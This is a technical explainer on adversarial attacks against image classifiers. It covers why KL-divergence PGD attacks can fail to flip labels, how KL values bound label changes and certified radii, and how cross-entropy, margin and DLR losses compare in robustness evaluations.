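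Gradient ascent may still miss the label flip. The derivative of the forward KL with respect to z is q − p, where q and p are now the probabilities of A. If the random start raises z even slightly, the derivative is positive, so each step raises z further until the search reaches the edge of the budget at 0.803. To flip the label, the search would have to go back through the clean input, where the divergence is zero. Symmetric noise raises z half of the time, so half of the starts fail. A cross-entropy attack on the predicted label always lowers z and flips the label every time.

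Each restart with fresh noise has a one-in-two chance of flipping the label, so the probability that n starts all fail is 1/2ⁿ, or about 3% for five starts and 0.1% for ten. Running the search once from the noise and once from its negative takes less computation, because in this model the two runs always go in opposite directions and one of them flips the label.

The attacker then keeps the run with the larger divergence, which doesn't require a label. In this model, that run always lowers the probability of the more likely class. If z is positive, z − t is closer to zero than z + t. The probability changes fastest around zero, so lowering z by t changes the probability more than raising it by t. The slope of the divergence with respect to t is the size of that change, |q − p|, so the divergence grows faster when z is lowered, for every t.

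For a confident classifier the difference is much larger. If the clean probability of A is 0.98 and the budget lets the attack move z by 5, raising z gives a divergence of 0.08, while lowering it gives 1.27 and flips the label. A search that starts with z above its clean value still ends at 0.08.

These numbers may not hold for deep networks. A linear logit has the same gradient everywhere, so a search that starts by raising z can never switch to lowering it. In a deep network the gradients of the logits change during the search, and a few large PGD steps can take it from raising the confidence in the label to lowering it, or the reverse. A perturbation and its negative might also both lower that confidence, or neither might. With ten classes, the search can also raise one rival while lowering another. The failure rate could therefore be well below one half, or above it if the network makes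 it easier to raise the confidence than to lower it. Trying both signs is still a useful precaution that takes little extra compute, but it no longer guarantees finding a flip that the budget allows.

A tester who wants a label flip can also take the first step with a cross-entropy attack on the predicted label, then switch to the KL divergence. This chooses the side deliberately instead of at random, at least for the first step.

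### Very confident classifiers

A random start gives a nonzero gradient, but it can be extremely small. In the two-class model, if noise moves z by 0.001, the weight q − p is about 0.001 × p(1 − p). That is 0.00024 at p = 0.6, but only 10⁻⁷ at p = 0.9999. When one class has nearly all the probability, the softmax is saturated, and changing the logits hardly affects its output.

With sign steps, a small gradient is a problem only when it is lost to rounding. Barron and colleagues calculate where this happens in terms of the logit margin, which in the two-class model is z. The probability of the top class rounds to exactly 1 when the margin exceeds about 5.5 in bfloat16 (a 16-bit format common in machine learning), 16.6 in 32-bit and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. In a cross-entropy attack on that class, the class's weight in the gradient is then exactly zero.

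The other classes' weights stay nonzero at larger logit gaps, because computers store numbers near zero far more precisely than numbers near 1. The same is true in the KL attack. If the top class's probability rounds to 1 in both outputs, the attack no longer pushes on that class directly, but it can still push on the others. Their probabilities round to zero only when their logits are much further behind. For 32-bit arithmetic, *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) puts this gap at about 103. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives the same figure, along with 16.6 for 16-bit and 744 for 64-bit numbers. Barron and colleagues put the 32-bit limit at about 88, roughly where such numbers start to lose precision before they reach zero.

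Such zero gradients occur in practice. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial attacks to voting, reports zero gradients at the softmax layer during PGD and attributes them to 32-bit arithmetic. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial from the security-testing library SecML-Torch, demonstrates the problem on an MNIST network trained in a way that makes its softmax saturate. Without a random start, 200 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy left all three test pictures correctly classified. With the difference between logits as the loss, the same attack made the network misclassify all three. In exact arithmetic, the cross-entropy gradient is not zero at the clean picture, so saturation must have stopped the first attack. Three pictures are too few to estimate a success rate, but the second attack shows that the network was not robust.

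Switching to 64-bit arithmetic extends these limits. Barron and colleagues also compute q − p from the differences between the logits, which avoids subtracting two nearly equal probabilities. Losses on the logits bypass the softmax. Multiplying the loss by a large constant won't help once the probabilities have been rounded.

Saturation also makes the top eigenvalue of H a poor measure of robustness. Zhao and colleagues found that images with a larger eigenvalue tended to need a smaller perturbation, and *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) built a defence on this link. But the eigenvalue can also be small because the classifier is very confident. Multiplying the logit in the two-class example by a positive constant c changes no input's label, so the distance to the nearest flip stays the same.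 The eigenvalue, however, is proportional to c²p(1 − p). That expression equals 0.24 for c = 1, 1.68 for c = 10 and 0.000004 for c = 50.

### What the log shows

These faults look different in a log of the search. SecML-Torch's *PGD Attack with TensorBoard Tracking* shows how to record the loss, the prediction, and the sizes of the perturbation and gradient at every step. For a KL attack, the probability of the originally predicted class is also worth recording. Here are two runs on the two-class example with a clean probability of 0.6. One starts with z slightly raised and the other with z slightly lowered, and each step moves z by 0.25.

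| Step | KL, start raised | Probability of A | KL, start lowered | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.602 | 0.000 | 0.598 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.660 | 0.008 | 0.536 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.714 | 0.032 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.762 | 0.071 | 0.412 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.803 | 0.123 | 0.356 |

The two loss columns are almost the same, so a tester who looked only at them would think both attacks were working. But from the first step, the probability of A moves in opposite directions in the two runs, and in the second run the label flips at step 2.

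The other faults look like this:

| Fault | Loss | Gradient | Label and perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No random start | Zero at every step | Zero at every step | Label unchanged, perturbation zero |
| No random start, but rounding errors | Zero at first, then rising | Around 10⁻⁸ at first, then much larger | First step is full-sized but arbitrary, and the label may or may not flip |
| Saturation | Zero or almost zero, even away from the clean picture | Tiny or exactly zero | Label unchanged with a probability printed as 1.000, and with a zero gradient the picture stays at its random start |

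If the code mistakenly computes p from the current picture instead of the clean one, the loss and gradient are both zero even after a random start, which can look like saturation. But if the top class has a probability of 0.6 and the gradient is still exactly zero away from the clean picture, the softmax is not saturated and a bug is more likely.

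## What a KL value says about the predicted label

Comparing the clean and perturbed outputs shows whether a KL attack flipped the label, but the KL value alone is not always enough to tell. For each clean output, the label cannot have flipped if the divergence is below some threshold. Reverse KL also has a threshold above which the label must have flipped, but no forward KL value, however large, guarantees a flip.

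### The lowest forward KL that allows a flip

The forward KL from the clean output p to the perturbed output q is convex in q and zero at q = p, so it never decreases along a straight line from p to an output with a different label. Somewhere on that line, the original top class ties with another class. The label change with the smallest divergence is therefore right next to a tie.

Suppose that the rival is the runner-up and that both classes end up with probability t. Their two terms in the forward KL can be rearranged as

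a ln(a/t) + b ln(b/t) = (a + b) ln((a + b)/2t) + a ln(2a/(a + b)) + b ln(2b/(a + b))

The first term on the right is what the two classes would contribute if we merged them into one class with clean probability a + b and perturbed probability 2t. Together with the terms of the remaining classes, it forms an ordinary KL divergence, so the sum cannot be negative. It is zero when 2t = a + b and the other classes keep their clean probabilities. The lowest forward KL at a tie is therefore

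a ln(2a/(a + b)) + b ln(2b/(a + b))

Changing the predicted label to a less likely rival would require a larger KL divergence, because the derivative of this expression with respect to b is ln(2b/(a + b)), which is negative when b is less than a.

For the cat-dog-fox output (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the formula gives a minimum of 0.173 − 0.122 = 0.051 nats, reached at the output (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). The perturbed output (0.44, 0.46, 0.10) changes the label to dog with a forward KL of 0.058 nats, close to the minimum needed to change the label.

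This threshold is at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because its first term is at most a ln 2 and its second is never positive. So a forward KL above ln 2 doesn't rule out a flip, whatever the clean output was.

### The reverse KL and a simpler bound

In the reverse KL, two classes level at t contribute t ln(t/a) + t ln(t/b), which equals 2t ln(t/√(ab)). They behave as if each had a clean probability of √(ab). With these replacements, the clean probabilities no longer sum to 1. They sum to

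η = 2√(ab) + 1 − a − b = 1 − (√a − √b)²

Dividing each of them by η gives a proper distribution r, and the reverse KL at a tie becomes KL(q‖r) − ln η. It is lowest when q = r, so the threshold is

−ln(1 − (√a − √b)²)

*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) proves this result with Lagrange multipliers. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) derives the same expression through convex duality. Both put the perturbed distribution first in the divergence, so the expression is a threshold for the reverse KL.

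For the cat-dog-fox output, the reverse threshold is 0.053 nats, reached at a perturbed output of about (0.447, 0.447, 0.105). The reverse threshold is always higher than the forward threshold, except when a = b, where both thresholds are zero. The gap is tiny here but large for confident outputs.

Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound that holds for both directions of the KL divergence. For a rival class to catch up, the probability the top class loses plus the probability the rival gains must be at least a − b, the gap between their clean probabilities. Hayes proves this in terms of the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all classes. The KL divergence is at least half the square of that sum, so changing the predicted label takes at least (a − b)²/2 nats.

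The table compares the three bounds for made-up clean outputs.

| Clean output | Pinsker bound | Forward threshold | Reverse threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.045 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) | 0.466 | 0.612 | 1.396 |
| 0.91, and nine classes at 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.583 | 1.306 |

At a forward KL of 0.3 nats, the predicted label can flip in the first row but not in the other two. An average KL over a test set is therefore hard to interpret. Two networks can have the same average while one has many flipped labels and the other has none, if the second is more confident on its clean images.

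The threshold applies only to the output the attack found. If an attack ends at 0.04 nats on the first picture, that perturbation did not flip the label, but a better search might find one that does. Ruling out a flip would require an upper bound on the maximum divergence within the budget, and an attack gives only a lower bound.

### Certified radii

Such an upper limit is available for classifiers that add random noise to their input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the classifier receives many copies of a picture, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the most frequent label is the prediction. Later papers call this randomized smoothing. The probabilities in p and q are then label frequencies, which, as Li and colleagues note, differ from softmax outputs.

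Their central lemma holds for any two lists of probabilities, however, so it also covers softmax outputs. It concerns the Rényi divergence, the family in which the KL divergence has order 1. If the top class changes, the divergence of order α from the clean to the perturbed distribution, with the perturbed one as the first argument, is at least

−ln(1 − a − b + 2M), with M = ((a^(1−α) + b^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α))

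M is a generalised mean of a and b. As α approaches 1, M approaches √(ab), and the bound becomes the reverse KL threshold. At order α = 2, M is the harmonic mean, and the threshold for the cat-dog-fox output is 0.105, compared with 0.053 for reverse KL. The divergence also increases with the order, so the higher threshold doesn't make order 2 twice as good at ruling out flips.

Each label is computed from a noisy copy of a picture, so the KL divergence between the label frequencies of two pictures is at most the KL divergence between the distributions of their noisy copies. That divergence is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. If it is below the reverse threshold, the predicted label cannot change. The certified radius is therefore σ times the square root of twice the threshold.

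Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a larger radius without using a divergence:

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. They also proved that no larger radius can hold for every classifier with the same top two frequencies. Here are the radii for two pairs of frequencies, with the Rényi order chosen to give the largest radius:

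| a, b | KL | Rényi, best order | Tight radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60, 0.30 | 0.325σ | 0.326σ | 0.389σ |
| 0.98, 0.015 | 1.67σ | 1.76σ | 2.11σ |

The KL threshold is exact for two lists of probabilities, but the radius derived from it is about a fifth too small in these examples. Reducing the noisy pictures to a single number loses some of the information.

Hayes lists the KL divergence between two Gaussians of variance σ² as ‖δ‖²/σ², twice the standard value, which makes the KL radius too small by a factor of √2. With the standard value, the KL radius for two classes equals the chi-squared radius, although Hayes ranks the chi-squared radius higher.

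In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues also restate the lemma with the clean distribution as the first argument. This doesn't affect their radius, because the KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is symmetric. But if applied to the forward KL of softmax outputs, the restated lemma would wrongly rule out some label flips. For the cat-dog-fox output, it would rule out flips below 0.0528 nats, although one is possible at 0.0510.

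### No forward KL guarantees a flip

Suppose a perturbation moves the cat-dog-fox output from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The classifier is now almost certain that the picture shows a cat, yet the forward KL is high:

| Class | p | q | p · ln(p/q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 0.60 | 0.98 | −0.294 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.020 |
| fox | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.230 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.956 |

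This is nearly 19 times the flip threshold and more than 16 times the divergence of (0.44, 0.46, 0.10), which does flip the label.

The forward KL has no upper limit, so shrinking the probabilities of dog and fox further can raise it to any value while the label stays cat. To reach 10 nats, each probability would have to fall to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹², which a real network may never output under a small perturbation budget.

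The search can also end at such an output because it started on the wrong side, as in the two-class example. A better search can avoid that failure, but here even a perfect search, which finds the largest divergence within the budget, may return an image with the original label.

### The reverse KL has a ceiling

The reverse KL has a maximum value among outputs that keep the label. These outputs form a region where no probability is negative and no other class exceeds the top class. Since the reverse KL is convex in q, it reaches its maximum at a corner of this region, where every other class either has zero probability or ties with the top class. The output at a corner is therefore uniform over some set of classes that includes the top one.

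If the set has m classes, the reverse KL at that corner is −ln m minus the average of ln p over the set. With three classes, we can check all the corners:

| Perturbed output (cat, dog, fox) | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.511 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.164 |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0.714 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.241 |

Reverse KL can be at most 0.714 nats if the predicted label stays the same, so any higher value guarantees a flip. With more classes, it is enough to check one set for each size m, made up of the top class and the m − 1 least likely classes. This set gives the largest reverse KL for its size because low clean probabilities lower the average of ln p.

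For the three clean outputs used above, the reverse KL then divides into ranges:

| Clean output | Flip impossible below | Flip certain above | Largest possible value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.053 | 0.714 | 2.30 |
| (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) | 1.40 | 2.07 | 5.30 |
| 0.91, and nine classes at 0.01 | 1.31 | 2.09 | 4.61 |

The upper end of the undecided range is more than 13 times the lower end for the uncertain output, but about 1.5 times for the two confident outputs. In the ten-class case, the KL value reaches the ceiling when the top class and any four others each have a probability of 0.2.

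A reverse KL of 2.5 for one of these pictures therefore means that the label flipped. But the ceiling doesn't make the reverse KL a stronger attack. On a given picture, the budget may allow both a flip with a reverse KL of 0.06 and a non-flip, such as (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), with a reverse KL of 0.42. The search would choose the non-flip because its KL is higher.

### Why confident pictures are safer from one failure

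In the two-class example, making an already confident classifier more confident added little divergence. The same holds with more classes. Suppose the attack raises the logit of the top class by g and leaves the others alone. The forward KL is then

ln(a·e^g + 1 − a) − a·g

Its slope with respect to g is the current probability of the top class minus a. That probability cannot exceed 1, so each further unit of g adds less than 1 − a nats.

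On the uncertain cat picture, raising the cat logit by 0.67 gives a forward KL of 0.051, equal to the flip threshold. Lowering it by ln(0.60/0.30), or 0.69, would instead make cat and dog equally likely. The two changes are almost the same size, so a high divergence on this picture may well mean that the classifier has become more confident in cat.

For the clean output (0.98, 0.015, 0.005), the cat logit would have to rise by about 31.6 to reach the flip threshold of 0.612 nats, but lowering it by 4.18 is enough to tie it with dog.

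High initial confidence is common in attack experiments on ordinary networks. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on a standard pretrained ResNet-50. They describe the starting point as usually a correct prediction with a probability of at least 0.9. At that level, each extra unit of the top logit adds less than 0.1 nats to the KL divergence. Their attacks were targeted and used the cross-entropy or the logits, so the experiment supports only the assumption that attacks start at high confidence.

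### Probability that spreads over many classes

Lowering the top class isn't enough to flip the label if the probability it loses goes to many rivals at once. Take ten classes with a clean output of 0.91 for the top class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Here are three perturbed outputs:

| Where the probability goes | Top class | Best rival | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
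| 0.80, evenly to all nine rivals | 0.11 | 0.099 | 2.21 | 1.72 | unchanged |
| 0.50, to one rival | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.69 | flipped |
| 0.80, to one rival | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.21 | 1.88 | flipped |

The cross-entropy in the table uses the top class as the label. If the budget allows only the first two outputs, a KL attack and a cross-entropy attack both produce the first and fail. The forward KL of the failed attack is 2.5 times that of the successful one.

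If the budget also allows the third output, its cross-entropy equals that of the first, because the top class has the same probability in both. The forward KL is slightly higher for the third. The forward KL weights each class by its clean probability, which is 0.01 for each of the eight classes that gain nothing in the third output. The even spread in the first output raises all eight, which lowers the divergence. The forward KL therefore depends partly on how probability is divided among the rivals, but on a confident picture their combined weight is only 0.09.

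Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give a similar example for the cross-entropy. With K classes and the correct class listed first, they compare two outputs:

- A: 1/K + ε for the correct class, 1/K − ε for the second, and 1/K for each of the others
- B: 0.5 − ε for the correct class, 0.5 + ε for the second, and 0 for the others

Only B is misclassified, but for small ε the cross-entropy is close to ln K for A and close to ln 2 for B. If there are more than two classes, an attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses A over B whenever both are available. With K = 10 and ε = 0.01, the losses are 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B.

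To apply this example to the forward KL, we need to replace B's exact zeros with the tiny positive values a softmax would output. Exact zeros would make the forward KL infinite, so a KL attack would choose B. The clean output assigns 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the other nine, which gives A a forward KL of 1.72 nats. B exceeds this only if each of the eight classes that had zeros falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁹. At 0.0001 each, B has a forward KL of only 0.89 nats, and a KL attack chooses A as well.

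Robey and colleagues also say that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the label remains correct. For the cross-entropy, this requires the number of classes to grow, as it does in their example. With a fixed number K of classes, the highest probability is at least 1/K, so the cross-entropy of a correctly classified picture is at most ln K. This limit is 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 6.91 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. A cross-entropy above ln K guarantees that the picture is misclassified, but no value of the forward KL does.

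A tester who runs a KL attack can check whether the label has flipped by recording the perturbed output's probability for the originally predicted class. The label has flipped if this probability is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and has not flipped if it is above 1/2, because no other class can then have a higher probability. Between these values, the tester also needs the highest probability among the other classes.

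### A measured pair of outputs

In *Sequential Difference Maximization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the same mismatch on a real network. They compared two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within the usual budget of 8/255. The correct label is class 4.

| | Class 4 (correct) | Class 6 | Other eight classes together | Cross-entropy | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
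| First version | 30.25% | 20.24% | 49.50% | 1.196 | failed |
| Second version | 34.74% | 57.45% | 7.81% | 1.057 | succeeded |

The failed version has the higher loss because the correct class has a lower probability in it. But the probability which that class lost was spread over many other classes, and none of them became more probable than class 4. Liu and colleagues call such images "non-adversarial examples with high loss values", and they designed a multi-stage attack to avoid them.

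Whether a KL attack would make the same mistake depends on the clean output p, which their comparison leaves out, but we can still work out when it would. The entropy of p is the same for both versions, so the forward KL of the first version minus that of the second is Σ p ln(q₂/q₁), where q₁ and q₂ are the two perturbed outputs. The logarithm is 0.14 for class 4, 1.04 for class 6 and negative for the other eight classes.

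If the clean output gives class 4 a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the nine other classes, the forward KL is 0.12 nats higher for the failed version than for the successful one. If the clean probability of class 4 is 0.91 instead, the failed version has the slightly lower KL, at 0.837 nats compared with 0.843. The two are equal when that probability is about 0.914.

Dividing the remaining clean probability evenly may be unrealistic. If nearly all of it belonged to class 6, the failed version would have the higher forward KL at every confidence. So using the whole clean output can correct the ranking only if the classes that lose probability in the successful version had enough clean probability.

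One pair of pictures is enough to show that this happens, but not how often. It can happen even when the outputs are not extreme. In this pair, neither version's output is near a uniform distribution, and the two losses differ by only 0.14.

### Do unlikely classes dominate the loss?

On ImageNet, nearly all of the 1,000 terms in the KL sum belong to classes to which the classifier assigns very low probability. *THAT* (Wu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) argues that these terms together dominate the KL loss in TRADES, and that the loss is most sensitive to unlikely classes because q is in the denominator and is smallest for them. The paper proposes this as a theoretical reason for the instability it reports in TRADES training on ImageNet.

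For the forward KL, the number of unlikely classes matters less than this suggests, because p multiplies each logarithm. Let τ be the total clean probability of the unlikely classes, or the "tail", and τ′ their total perturbed probability. Their terms add up to

τ ln(τ/τ′) + τ·D

Here D is the KL divergence within the tail, with both sets of tail probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. If every tail class shrinks by the same factor, D is zero, and 998 classes contribute the same amount as a single class with the same total probability.

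Take a clean output with 0.90 for the top class, 0.05 for the runner-up and 0.05 spread evenly over the other 998 classes. In both of the following perturbed outputs, the top class falls to 0.60:

| Perturbed output (top, runner-up, tail) | Top term | Runner-up term | Tail terms | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) | 0.365 | −0.097 | 0 | 0.268 |
| (0.60, 0.395, 0.005) | 0.365 | −0.103 | 0.115 | 0.377 |

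Even if every tail class loses nine tenths of its probability, the tail terms add up to less than a third of the top term. They would match it only if each tail probability fell by a factor of about 1,500.

Uneven changes within the tail also contribute little in this example. If the logits of the tail classes move by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1, D is about 0.5, and multiplying by τ gives 0.025 nats.

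The argument about small values of q holds for the derivative of the forward KL with respect to a class's q, which is −p/q and becomes very large in magnitude when q falls far below p. But an attack changes q only through the logits, and the gradient with respect to a logit is q − p. For a tail class that starts at 0.00005 and loses probability, this gradient is at most 0.00005 in magnitude. The magnitudes for all 998 tail classes add up to at most 0.05, compared with 0.30 for the top class at 0.60.

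The claim is much more plausible when the classifier is uncertain. Suppose the top class has probability 0.30, the runner-up 0.10 and the tail 0.60. If the tail shrinks tenfold and the top two classes gain the lost probability in proportion to their own, the output becomes (0.705, 0.235, 0.06). The forward KL is 1.04 nats, with 1.38 from the tail and negative terms from the other two classes. That is about 20 times the flip threshold of 0.052, yet the top class's lead over the runner-up has grown from 0.20 to 0.47.

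This may be closer to the networks that Wu and colleagues had in mind. Their ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training classified only 50.81% of clean ImageNet images correctly. If its confidence roughly matched its accuracy, about half of its probability was outside the top class on average, though the share of that in the tail would vary between images. The claim depends on the tail's total clean probability, which a tester can calculate for a given network.

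A single unlikely class can dominate the reverse KL if it gains probability. In the earlier clean output, the top class has a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up has 0.05. Moving 0.30 from the top class to the runner-up gives a reverse KL of 0.44 nats, while moving it to one of the 998 tail classes gives 2.37 nats. The forward KL is 0.27 nats in the first case and 0.36 in the second. The predicted label stays the same in both cases because the top class still has a probability of 0.60.

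## Choosing a loss when the label must change

An attacker who wants to change the label can usually do better with a loss other than KL divergence. In a direct comparison on two networks, a KL attack lowered accuracy by only about half as much as a cross-entropy attack. Other losses improve on cross-entropy, mainly by comparing the label with one particular rival class.

### KL and cross-entropy on the same networks

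Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, ran PGD with three losses on two ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. One network had been through standard adversarial training and the other through TRADES. Each attack took 20 steps of 0.003 within a budget of 0.031 in the maximum norm. The third loss was their own measure, which the attacker minimises:

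√( Σ (q_k − q_y)² / (K − 1) )

Here y is the correct label and K is the number of classes. The measure is large when the probability of y is far from the probabilities of all the other classes.

They also used the margin loss and AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks described below, to attack networks trained in these two ways. The table gives the networks' accuracy under each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

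| Attack | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.10% | 82.65% |
| KL divergence | 68.03% | 68.87% |
| Standard-deviation measure | 53.95% | 54.32% |
| Cross-entropy | 52.78% | 52.82% |
| Margin loss | 51.80% | 51.82% |
| AutoAttack | 47.95% | 48.96% |

The margin attack used slightly different settings, with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255. The difference probably matters little, because the cross-entropy attack gave the same two figures under both.

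On the first network, the KL attack lowered accuracy by 16 points and the cross-entropy attack by 31. The ratio fits the earlier two-class example, in which half of the KL searches start towards higher confidence and never reverse. But that may be a coincidence, since the comparison gives only final accuracies, not the direction of each search. Some of the gap may also come from pictures that the classifier first got wrong and the KL attack corrected. To explain the whole gap, the attack would have to correct nearly all of those pictures, so corrections are unlikely to be the main reason.

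The standard-deviation measure did almost as well as cross-entropy, although it reaches its minimum when all classes are tied. Evidently, an attack can work well even if the optimum of its loss does not change the label, as long as the loss lowers the label's score and the perturbation budget is too small to reach that optimum.

In *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020) also advise against the KL divergence. They perturb a picture to change the logits of a network pre-trained on ImageNet, hoping to fool another network fine-tuned from it. They say in one sentence, without measurements, that with losses such as the KL divergence "the optimization can be hard to converge". Their algorithm also starts exactly at the clean picture, where the gradient is zero for the KL divergence but not for the loss they chose. The lack of a random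 start could therefore explain the difficulty, and the remark is only weak evidence against a KL attack that has one.

### Cross-entropy and the margin loss

The cross-entropy attack, which maximises −ln q_y, fixes the two faults of the KL attack that do the most harm at the start of a search. Its gradient is not zero at the clean image, and it always pushes the label's logit down. But it can still spread the probability taken from the label across too many other classes.

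The margin loss, which comes from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, compares the label with its best rival:

max over j ≠ y of z_j, minus z_y

The margin loss has weight −1 on the label, +1 on the best rival and 0 on every other class. It is positive exactly when a rival has a higher probability than the label. In the earlier ten-class example, the margin loss is −0.11 for the output that spread the gain over nine rivals and 0.22 for the one that gave 0.50 to a single rival. It is therefore higher for the output that changes the predicted class, whereas cross-entropy and the forward KL were both lower for that output.

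*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) points out that the margin loss is also the sum of two cross-entropy losses. An untargeted attack maximises −ln q_y, and an attack targeted at class t maximises ln q_t. Their sum is ln(q_t/q_y), which equals z_t − z_y because the softmax denominator cancels. The margin loss therefore keeps its full gradient when the softmax saturates.

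However, some apparent advantages of the margin loss come from the search method. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes tests of a published defence in which PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin loss, at the same budget of 0.1. The code moved the image by the gradient itself instead of by its sign. The size of the cross-entropy gradient can vary by several orders of magnitude, much more than that of the margin loss, so many of the cross-entropy steps may have been far too small.

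### The difference-of-logits ratio

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how much the scale of the logits can matter. They attacked a published CIFAR-10 network using PGD on the cross-entropy with a budget of 0.031. Almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and the attack barely worked. Dividing all the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective, though it changes no prediction.

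Their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin loss by another difference between logits:

DLR = (max over j ≠ y of z_j − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) is the highest logit and z_(3) the third highest. Adding a constant to all the logits or multiplying them by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the label has the highest logit and is positive once another class does. It needs at least three classes.

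With sign steps, multiplying the logits by a fixed constant would not affect an attack on the margin loss either, apart from rounding, because only the size of the gradient changes. The DLR loss's ratio helps more when the scale depends on the picture. Halving the cat-dog-fox logits (1.79, 1.10, 0) raises the margin loss from −0.69 to −0.35, although cat still has the highest logit. An attacker could keep shrinking the logits and bring the margin loss close to zero without ever changing the label. The DLR loss stays at −0.39 however much the logits shrink.

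To find the DLR weights while the label is on top, write D for z_(1) − z_(3) and differentiate:

- label: −(z_(2) − z_(3))/D²
- best rival: 1/D
- third class: −(z_(1) − z_(2))/D²

At the clean output (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) with the label cat, the four losses give these weights:

| Loss | cat | dog | fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
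| DLR | −0.34 | 0.56 | −0.22 |

The DLR loss raises dog and lowers both of the others. It has a weakness when the second and third classes are nearly tied, because its weight on the label is then close to zero. With logits of 10, 1 and 0.8, for example, the weight on the label is 2% of the weight on the best rival. Most of the step then separates the two rivals, while the label stays far ahead of both.

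Croce and Hein compared the three label-based losses on 43 networks trained for robustness in the maximum norm. They used Auto-PGD (APGD), their version of PGD with an automatic step size. The step size starts at twice the budget and is halved when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. The attack then continues from the best image so far. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points stronger. For networks trained with a Euclidean budget, the choice of loss made little difference.

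On newer networks, whether the margin loss or DLR is stronger depends on the search. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, tested both losses on 30 robust networks, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The margin loss was stronger on 28 networks with APGD, but DLR was stronger on 22 with their own search, which combines each gradient with the previous search direction. The two losses never differed by more than 0.62 points with either search. The gaps were larger in 2020 probably because many defences in that collection had misleading gradients. If so, DLR is mainly useful for preventing bad failures.

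### One search for each rival

The margin and DLR losses follow whichever rival is currently ahead, which may not be the one that is easiest to raise above the label. The attacker can instead run a targeted attack for each of several rivals t. Croce and Hein use this form of their loss:

(z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" changes the denominator of the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss for targeted attacks. With the original denominator, the targeted loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the true label has the highest logit and the target class has the third highest. The new denominator also uses the fourth-highest logit, so the targeted loss needs at least four classes.

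For each image, the targeted attack was run against the nine wrong classes with the highest clean logits and compared with five random starts of the untargeted attack. The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On one CIFAR-10 network, it lowered robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

Robey and colleagues reach a similar attack from the definition of misclassification. Their method, called BETA, works as follows:

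1. For every rival j, search for the perturbation that maximises z_j − z_y.
2. Compare the final values for all the rivals.
3. Keep the perturbation with the highest one.

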